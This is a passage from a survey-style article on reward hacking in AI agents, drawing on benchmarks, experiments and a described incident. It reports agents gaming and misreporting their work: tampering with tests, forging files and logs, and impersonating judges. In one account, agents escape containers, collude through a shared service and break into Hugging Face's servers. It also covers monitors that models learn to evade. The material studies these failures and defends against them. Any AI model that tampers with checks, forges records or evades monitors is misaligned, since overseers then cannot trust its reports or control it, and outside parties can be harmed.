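The method measures behaviour on contradictory tasks, and agents may behave differently on ordinary ones. Gabor and colleagues point out that a programmer should often correct a wrong test, although here the agents were told not to. An agent that cheats only when no honest solution exists would score very badly on ImpossibleBench but do little harm on well-made tasks.

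### Planting shortcuts and watching them

A developer can also leave a shortcut in a task that can be solved honestly, and record whether the agent takes the shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with text games such as Wordle and Battleship. The agent could also explore a simulated file system that contained, depending on the game, the solution, source code with an exploitable bug, or files that let the agent read and alter the opponent's instructions. Software recorded each time the agent used one of these.

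In May 2026, twelve models had an average shortcut rate of 17.2% across the four kinds of shortcut. Individual models' averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 20.2%. Rates also differed widely by kind of shortcut. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but triggered planted bugs in 28% of its runs. Five models tested on games of varying difficulty generally took more shortcuts as the games got harder. The researchers acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

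*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extends the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. The researchers put the reference solution and the held-out tests in a folder called `admin` and installed software that records every access to these planted files. Each agent attempted each task under five sets of instructions. The table, with figures published in August 2026, gives the share of completed runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

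| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking vulnerabilities" | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read `admin` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

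The second column of figures is probably the most useful, because a developer can always ask an agent not to cheat but rarely knows which shortcut to forbid. The first column is harder to interpret. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The software counts this as a hack even though the agent disclosed it.

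Forbidding a specific action left room for evasion. When told not to read the contents of `admin`, GLM-5.2 ran the solution script and reasoned that running it was different from reading it. The recorded rates are also lower bounds on the overall rate of shortcuts, because the software detects only the planted ones.

Roth and colleagues also ran four of these models, all except Gemini, on the two older benchmarks. The models cheated on 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench but at most 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. The paper doesn't describe the prompts for these tests, so the results don't establish that cheating on ImpossibleBench has increased since 2025. They do show that no single benchmark can rank models by how much they game their graders in general.

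### How the truth gets out

Held-back ground truth works as a measure only while the agent can't obtain it. Developers sometimes leak it by accident, as when the history of some SWE-bench Pro repositories contained the later fixes. The planted folder in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench imitates such an accident, and the results suggest that an agent that finds the answers will often use them. The gap between the agent's visible and hidden scores then shrinks for the wrong reason, because the leaked answers raise the hidden score too.

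An agent can also find the held-out answers itself. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recovered answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-search questions, while taking the test. Keeping an answer out of the prompt offers little protection if the agent has a web browser and the answer is somewhere online. Developers can restrict network access, but doing so in a test of web search removes much of what they want to measure.

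The third way is slower and doesn't require misconduct by the agent. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and runs them all on the same 100 hidden tests. Chance alone typically moves each score by about 5 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the reported score is about 9 points too high, even though no model had access to the hidden tests. With 1,000 tests, the excess is about 3 points.

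Larger test sets reduce this luck but not the systematic errors. If the hidden tests consistently accept a certain kind of bad solution, choosing the best hidden score favours versions that produce it. The effect builds up when the developer bases the next round of training on the winner, and selection is then, in effect, a reward set by the hidden tests. The SpecBench search that preferred the lookup table shows how quickly selection alone can favour a bad solution once a candidate exploits the score. A developer can keep a separate set of tests for final reports, but it stays independent only as long as nobody uses its results to make decisions.

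### Spending the truth on training

Reliable labels are expensive, and any label held back for measurement can't be used to improve the model. Wen and colleagues' experiment with training on ground truth shows how valuable it can be as a reward. But if the developer uses all the known answers to set the reward, they have nothing independent with which to check those answers for errors.

Measurement usually needs fewer labels than training does, though its returns diminish, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels.

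*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied the training side of this problem by asking how to divide a fixed budget between a few good labels and many poor ones when fine-tuning language models to classify text. In some conditions it was best to buy many poor labels, in others a few good ones, and in others still a mixture reached higher accuracy for less money than either alone. But the poor labels were fixed in advance. When a model's own outputs determine which mistakes the grader makes, training on more cheap labels can teach the model to cause more of those mistakes. It then also matters which outputs get the expensive labels, as in the targeted audits of Li, Wang and colleagues.

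In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of turning hidden truth into feedback. They added tests of combined features to the visible set but kept the original hidden tests back. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database task, apparently because the agent could now see what it had missed. It grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks. More visible tests help when the agent is able to do the work and lacks only information. The researchers could detect these differences between tasks only because they had kept the original tests hidden.

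In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from agents reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which can be solved without cheating. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, though they could still write code that recognised particular tests.

### What the gap reveals about each kind of gaming

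Held-back ground truth is most useful for catching shortcuts that work only on a particular check. Hidden tests expose most stored answers, and hidden tests of a different kind from the visible ones also expose systems whose features work separately but not together. Hidden tests miss any shortcut that exploits a weakness shared by the visible and hidden tests.

Held-out ground truth is also the strongest of the five remedies against persuasive errors, because an argument can't change an answer that somebody settled independently. Wen and colleagues could see the gap in their study only because they had such answers. But there may be no answer to hold back for research advice or a business plan.

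If an agent tampers with the visible tests and its solution doesn't work, the hidden score stays low, and the gap between the two scores reveals the tampering. If the solution works anyway, as in the Gemini run that edited the test script, only a log or a comparison of the files shows the tampering. Hidden tests also reveal unfinished work whatever the agent reports, but they don't show whether it falsely claimed to have finished or concealed a failure. Nor can they detect a false claim about how it reached a correct result.

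Hidden tests of correctness rarely detect work done for show, because a correct program passes them even when it comes with verbose output the user didn't want. To detect this waste, the developer would have to hold back a measure of what the work was worth to the user, which is much harder to obtain than a set of test cases.

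## When the agent can alter the check or the evidence

Hidden tests reveal a gap only if the test program reports what happened. Similarly, a log helps if it shows the commands that actually ran, and state inspection helps if the stored files came from the work they seem to record. A verifier or an audit helps only if the agent can't rewrite the program or the material under review. An agent that can alter any of these can choose what the grader sees, so it doesn't need to influence the grader's judgement.

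In the model of Lang and colleagues, the score for a run is (B·G)(O(s)), where O(s) is what the grader observes. If an agent can produce a favourable observation o*, such as "all tests passed", from any state, its score is (B·G)(o*) whether or not the work is any good, so the reward contains no information about the task. The incentive to tamper also grows as tasks get harder. If an honest attempt passes with probability p and tampering passes with probability t, tampering earns more reward on average whenever t > p. A harder task lowers p but usually leaves t unchanged.

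### Where an agent can reach the check

*The Verification Horizon* distinguishes tampering with the tests and expected outputs from tampering with the software that runs them, for example by changing its time limits or which tests it runs. Agents have also tampered with things well outside these two categories.

| Point of contact | What the agent alters | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test code | The rules that decide whether work passes | A small model replaced the function that evaluated its programs. |
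| Test data | The inputs or the expected answers | Models in Countdown-Code changed the target to an easier one. |
| Scoring process | How the tests run, or how their results reach the grader | An auditing system passed SWE-bench tasks by overwriting the test results. |
| Stored state | Files that a grader takes as proof of earlier work | A model submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file. |
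| Logs | The record of what the agent did | Agents made a log show a different command from the one that ran. |
| Systems around the sandbox | Shared services, or other organisations' servers | Agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed past incidents and grouped the design flaws behind them into eight classes. Three of them (leaked answers, loose text matching and gaps in the scoring logic) mostly lead to shortcuts that leave the check intact. The other five give the agent some control over the evaluation:

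- The agent and the evaluator share an environment.
- The evaluator executes code or data that the agent supplied.
- The evaluator trusts output that the agent could have influenced.
- A language-model judge reads text from the agent that can act as an instruction.
- The agent has permissions that the task doesn't require.

A flaw may be harmless until it combines with another. Internet access, for example, gives an agent no advantage on a test if nothing useful is online.

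### A small model learns to replace its test

In a controlled experiment published in December 2025, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems, using the same rewards as the LeetCode audits (0.5 for a well-formed answer that failed and 3.5 for a pass). The prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the program, but not the fact that the model could replace this function by supplying its own version.

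Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of responses. During training, it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. The researchers then tested the trained models on other problems, varying the function's name to make sure the models hadn't just memorised it. In 79% of cases the program passed the model's own evaluation but failed the real tests. In another 14% the program was correct, but the model had still replaced the function. Models trained without the loophole cheated in about 0% of cases.

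These models had no examples of cheating to copy, and no prompt encouraged it. Cheating was rare at first, but it earned the full reward a few times and GRPO reinforced it. The experiment covers one loophole and one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, so the change may happen at a different speed in other settings.

### How well imperfect monitors worked

The researchers then added a monitor that flagged suspected cheating, and tried two ways of using its verdicts. A penalty subtracted the passing reward from each flagged response's score. Screening removed flagged responses from the training step. The researchers ran each version three times.

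With a monitor that was always right, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Screening did slightly worse because it removed only successful cheats, so correct programs that included a replacement function stayed in the training data and continued to reinforce the habit. Both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

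Real monitors make mistakes, so the researchers also tested three kinds of imperfect monitor:

- They took the perfect monitor and made it give the wrong verdict 10% or 30% of the time. With 10% errors, the penalty failed in one of three runs, and cheating averaged 15%.
- They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet the penalty based on it kept cheating at 0%. Screening with the same probe failed in one run.
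- They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. Its accuracy fell to about 50% in training, mostly because of false alarms, since it still caught roughly 85–95% of the cheating. The penalty gave some protection, while screening failed in two of three runs.

Less accurate monitors generally produced worse programmers, because they penalized or discarded honest work. Otherwise the results don't support a firm ranking. Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate of 40–60%, so one unlucky run out of three can change an average a lot.

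The penalty's one clear failure has a simple explanation. When the monitor catches 90% of the cheating, a cheating response earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. A penalty that only cancels the reward therefore leaves cheating ahead of failing whenever the monitor misses some of it. Leaving false alarms aside, the inspection condition for audits implies that this monitor needs a penalty above 3/0.9, or about 3.3.

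That calculation assumes the monitor catches a fixed share of cheating, but a model can learn to lower that share. In runs that ended in cheating, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. The judge was worse at reading long responses, and in one run the responses became unusually long. Another model seemed to add more misleading comments to its code as it got past the probe, though the researchers consider this speculative.

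They also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable and removes that permission afterwards. The idea is that the model learns to cheat only with permission. Some of these models rarely cheated at test time, but others did so almost as often as models trained without any protection.

### Exploits in thirteen larger models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, May 2026) measured how often 13 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, exploited flaws when an honest solution was available. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. The prompt doesn't mention monitoring. A grader outside the agent's sandbox recomputes the correct results on hidden data. Separate software checks the record of the agent's commands and file accesses for exploits, so a run can be counted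 as both correct and dishonest.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with OpenAI's o3 at 11.8%. Tampering was only one of six categories of exploit. The most common, at 31%, was skipping required steps and forging the files those steps should have produced. Reading leaked information made up another 24%. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the program that would check its submission, saw that the program never loaded the model, and submitted plausible figures with an empty model file.

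Thaman then hardened the environment by varying the intermediate results, verifying individual steps, protecting the files and formats that the evaluation relied on, and giving agents access to fewer files. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Protecting the evaluation was the most effective single change, but on its own it reduced exploits by only 41.5%.

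Some of that reduction came from removing leaks rather than preventing tampering. But Thaman modelled the unhardened version on common practice and did not make it deliberately weak. Test files and scoring scripts often sit in the agent's workspace.

Harder tasks had the opposite effect. When Thaman made the honest solution harder without adding new ways to cheat, exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. The change for a single low-rate model could be chance, but a rise in all 13 is hard to attribute to chance. The rise fits the earlier inequality, since the harder tasks lowered p and left the exploits in place.

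### One measurement with three results

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. On another, it recovered hidden source code that described the expected answer.

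| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures assumes the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. An evaluator can therefore detect the cheating and still not know the correct score.

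Other models have also cheated at high rates in METR's tests. According to Rogero, METR reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, partly by trying to steal the grading criteria.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

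### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it after six days at OpenAI.

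In each ExploitGym task, an agent must attack software through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. Within hours, they worked out how to generate valid flags without attacking anything.

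The agents could have submitted those flags and passed, because OpenAI had not implemented a check on how an agent obtained its flag. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would examine each transcript to find out. So, to make a false result look legitimate, they tried to substitute easier targets, alter their transcripts and interfere with the scoring.

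About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this work. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer rather than steal answers. Many already believed that their own tasks had no legitimate solution.

Some agents falsified log entries. They broke out of their containers, the isolated environments in which they ran, and replaced part of the system that executed tool calls, so the transcript could show one command while another ran. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). The cases they noticed were all small tests, such as a command that should have printed one word and appeared to print another. They used language models to read most of the material and know that these models missed some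 cases. More skilful forgeries would also have been harder to find.

The agents found no way to rewrite earlier transcript entries during the period under investigation. Several deleted or edited the log files inside their own containers, but the transcripts that the investigators read came from outside those containers. The preparations for falsifying a command also remained visible in the transcript.

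The agents didn't try to disguise their reasoning text, and many discussed the plan openly in it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI avoids training on that text, so the agents had not learned to treat it as something a scorer reads. If so, the most useful evidence remained available because OpenAI had not used it to set rewards.

Agents can also pass cheating on to other agents in more ordinary setups. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), coding models scored close to zero for cheating when they worked under an honest planning model, but up to 40.9 under one that cheated.

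### What each defence depends on

The most direct defence is to run the check somewhere the agent can't reach, using clean copies of the files. In *Maco-RL* (2026), developers isolated the protected test files and restored the originals so that the agents' edits couldn't affect the final score. This works only if the clean copy includes everything that can influence the result. SWE-bench also restores its listed test files, but Wang and colleagues found that it left other files from the agent in place. One such file was enough to change the reported result of nearly every test.

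A coding verifier also has to run the agent's program to test it. If the program runs alongside the scoring code, it can interfere with the score even after the agent has stopped. A safer design runs the program in one environment and passes only its output to another, where the evaluator compares it with the expected answer instead of accepting the program's own report that it passed.

The harness's log is trustworthy only while the agent can't tamper with any part of the harness. In the Hugging Face transcripts, the harness accurately recorded the data it received, but the agents had taken over the harness component that supplied that data.

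Read-only logs protect against a different attack, in which the agent later removes evidence of what it did. The harness sends each entry to storage that the agent can't modify, which explains why deleting files inside a container achieved so little in July. But a read-only log preserves false entries as securely as true ones. It also protects only what the harness has already stored, so an agent that can stop the recording may still hide what it does next.

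A grader can rely less on any one record by requiring several to agree. For example, in Thaman's multi-step tasks, one step identifies a suspicious period in a log and the next extracts the events from that period. The grader recomputes the earlier results and checks that the later ones match, so a forged file in the right format fails if its contents don't follow from the original data. This defence depends on the records being independent. If the agent controls the machine that holds both the log and the files, it may be able to forge both, and their agreement then proves very little.

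### Attacking a benchmark before an agent does

Developers can also look for these flaws before they use a benchmark. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to do this. It first studies how the benchmark runs and where the evaluator handles material from the agent being tested. It then searches for the eight classes of flaw and tries to write an exploit that earns the highest score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit counts only if it goes through the benchmark's official procedure and uses only information and actions available to an ordinary agent.

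BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to the risk. A shared environment was a relatively rare flaw, but it often made every task in a benchmark exploitable at once.

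These figures measure how many tasks an agent *could* cheat on, and actual cheating can be less common. In Thaman's experiment, which used an environment modelled on the same common practice, the average exploit rate before hardening was 6.5%. But training can close much of the gap between possible and actual cheating, as it did for the small LeetCode model within 100 steps.

Wang and colleagues also had a second agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost always failed. But when BenchJack attacked again, the number of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. On the others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it found ways around the repairs. Those benchmarks don't separate the agent from the evaluator well enough, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they need to be redesigned.

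The researchers continued with AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks that had responded well. Three rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, so a more capable attacker might still succeed.

### Whether closing one route opens another

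Rogero argues that capable agents often escalate when developers close one way of cheating. One of his examples comes from the Qwen team, which removed the parts of software repositories that revealed the accepted fixes. Later in training, agents tried to reconnect to the online copies or download them by other means. The agents were retrieving answers rather than tampering, but the example directly tests what agents do when they meet a barrier.

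Agents had found another route for cheating, but the team couldn't disconnect the network because agents needed it to install packages and read documentation. The team instead introduced a broader block on any command that combined a repository link with a download tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. As far as the team could tell from inspecting runs by hand, this effectively stopped the cheating. The average run also grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team interprets as a growing ability to handle long tasks.

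Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models had exploited an internal system for more than two months before a crash in early July revealed this. OpenAI withdrew the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days, agents had found a new way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

The reply to Rogero's argument is that hardening does lower the rate of cheating. In Thaman's experiment it removed almost nine tenths of the exploits with no measurable loss of useful work. If agents had simply switched to other routes, the total would have stayed about the same. (The software that counted exploits could have missed unfamiliar ones, although Thaman found none in a manual check of 50 unflagged runs.)

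The two sets of results are compatible if agents compare their options. Thaman's agents could still solve their tasks honestly, and hardening made cheating the harder option. Many of the ExploitGym agents had no honest way to pass, so when one exploit was blocked, they looked for another. Developers can therefore make hardening more effective by removing broken tasks or by letting agents report that a task is impossible. A similar reporting option sharply reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3 in ImpossibleBench.

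A lower rate also does not measure severity. Hardening removes the easy exploits first, so those that remain may involve more persistent and more damaging behaviour. A developer who reports a fall from 6.5% to 0.8% should also describe the behaviour in the remaining 0.8%.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Tampering in training may change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat while training on coding tasks. According to Rogero's summary, the model also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Thaman adds that in some tests it pretended to share its developers' aims. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining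 problem.

Inoculation prompting worked better against this spread. Its results in the LeetCode experiment were uneven, but that experiment measured whether a model learned to cheat, not whether cheating led to other misconduct. However, Dubiński and colleagues reported in April 2026 that common remedies, including inoculation prompting, can leave the wider misbehaviour in place but make it appear only in certain contexts.

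Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, studied a related change in July 2026. They gave versions of o3 different beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, and observed which the model followed when these conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed.

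## Tasks with no decisive check

All five remedies need something that settles whether the work is good, such as a test result, a database entry or an answer that somebody already knows. A fuzzy task has nothing of the kind, because at least one of these is missing:

- An agreed criterion. Two experienced editors can disagree about whether an essay is good without either of them being wrong about a fact.
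- A truth that people can learn in time. A plan for a city's water supply over the next 30 years may be sound or ruinous, but nobody will know until long after the grade is due.
- A grader able to recognise success. A research result may be definitely right or wrong, yet only a few specialists could tell, and not quickly.

Many tasks lack more than one of these. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees, first in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

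### Why complete evidence can still mislead

Suppose an agent writes the water plan, and the grader gets the full log and the final files. The plan assumes that household water use will keep falling each year, as it did over the past decade, but that decline came from a one-off switch to efficient appliances. The assumption is on page 12, with a graph, and the log shows the agent reading the data behind it. A grader who finds the assumption reasonable will give the plan a high mark.

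This is a persuasive error, so showing the grader more won't correct it. Training on such grades favours plans whose weak points look reasonable, just as training in Wen and colleagues' experiments favoured convincing wrong answers. Developers therefore also try to improve how the grader judges what it sees on fuzzy tasks.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

The most common method replaces one overall impression with many small judgements, using a rubric of separate criteria written for each prompt. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, while language models generate those in RubricHub, a large training collection, from reference answers. During training, a second language model, the judge, reads each response and decides whether it meets each criterion.

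Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula for combining the verdicts. Criterion k has a weight w_k, which is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable, and g_k is 1 if the judge says that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = [ Σ w_k·g_k over the positive weights + Σ |w_k|·(1 − g_k) over the negative weights ] / Σ |w_k|.

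The reward lies between 0 and 1, and GRPO compares it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists the warning signs that need urgent care | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the dose of paracetamol depends on weight | 3 | No | Yes |
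| Uses clear language | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −4 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 11/14 = 0.79 | 10/14 = 0.71 |

The safer answer, A, scores higher only because the rubric's author included a criterion about aspirin. Without that criterion, A would score 0.7 and B would score 1.

### Credit that stronger judges would refuse

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a cheap judge or a stronger, more expensive one. To check whether the rewards were deserved, they had three frontier models from different companies grade the same responses against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three frontier models rejected.

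| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel before training (medical, science) | 83%, 76% | 92%, 92% |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the credit the model was learning to get was unearned. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

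The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36%, the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied. In 29%, it accepted a related concept or merely the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

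The researchers also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. In every run, this measure and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the weak judge's score was still climbing at or near the end. By Moya and colleagues' reasoning, no signal that comes only from the model and its rewards can guarantee detection, so a developer would have to confirm for each new task that the measure still tracks the panel's score.

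### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A better judge doesn't help with criteria that nobody wrote down. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

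On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be wrong, wordy or irrelevant. As training went on, the responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

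This evidence is correlational, and the panel consists of language models, which may share blind spots. But the reversal came from the same models evaluating the same answers, so general harshness or leniency can't explain it.

### Planting a bias to watch it spread

In ordinary training, nobody knows which of a judge's preferences a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a preference of their own. They gave each response an ordinary rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the bonus began to drive training.

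They tried each feature on two datasets, and in six of the eight combinations a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit the bonus. The total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. A model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench after training, down from 42.8 before. The same training without the bonus produced a score of 47.4.

Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training then reinforced the feature along with answer quality. Self-praise was more common in poor answers at first, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it on both datasets. This pattern comes from six runs, but it suggests that the most dangerous biases favour features that good work also has, such as thoroughness.

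Wang and colleagues also built an agent that compares early and late responses in the training log to find when exploitation began. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, even though it couldn't see the separate scores. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained exploitation, so this test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

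### Making rubrics harder to exploit

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried removing a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion affects the reward every time. They scored all responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric to keep the scores comparable. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, checked the results on separate benchmarks.

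On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The method reduces the decline but doesn't prevent it. The stronger judge also graded against rubrics, so the experiment provides little evidence about qualities the rubrics don't cover.

*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training begins. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests automatically generated rubrics on questions that can't be answered from the available evidence. On such questions, a rubric that requires specific facts may reward a model for inventing them.

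### Giving the judge an opponent's objections

Instead of dividing the judgement into criteria, a developer can give the judge help in finding errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to play two roles. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.)

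1. The generator receives a mathematics problem and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge, a weaker model that doesn't change during training, reads all three and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward is r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r.

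The judge doesn't see either player's private reasoning. The critique adds no new evidence about the problem, but it can point out a false step that the judge would otherwise miss. In terms of the earlier model, debate leaves the observation almost unchanged and is meant to correct the belief. It also changes the incentive, since a player gets less reward for a persuasive error if the critic can expose it.

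The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. Without a critic, the generator's reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

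With a critic, the impersonation didn't develop and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training used the right answers. The more important benefit is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because on a fuzzy task a developer has no accuracy curve to show when to stop training.

The critic also learned to mislead. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues consider this the default outcome of debate training with current models. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this growth in length, but they also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. In one version, the critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but it eventually stopped doing so because it received no reward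 for agreeing.

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The critic responded by inventing quotations and bluffing. Letting the generator reply to the critique offset much of the damage, although the replies contained all-caps text and accusations.

All of this concerns problems whose answer is a single correct number. A critic can point to a wrong line in a calculation, and the judge can check that line. If the dispute is about whether an essay is shallow or a plan's assumption is reasonable, the judge may have nothing to check and may side with the better arguer. Kenton and colleagues list such tasks as the next step, so we don't yet know whether debate helps with them.

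### Rewarding only the parts that can be checked

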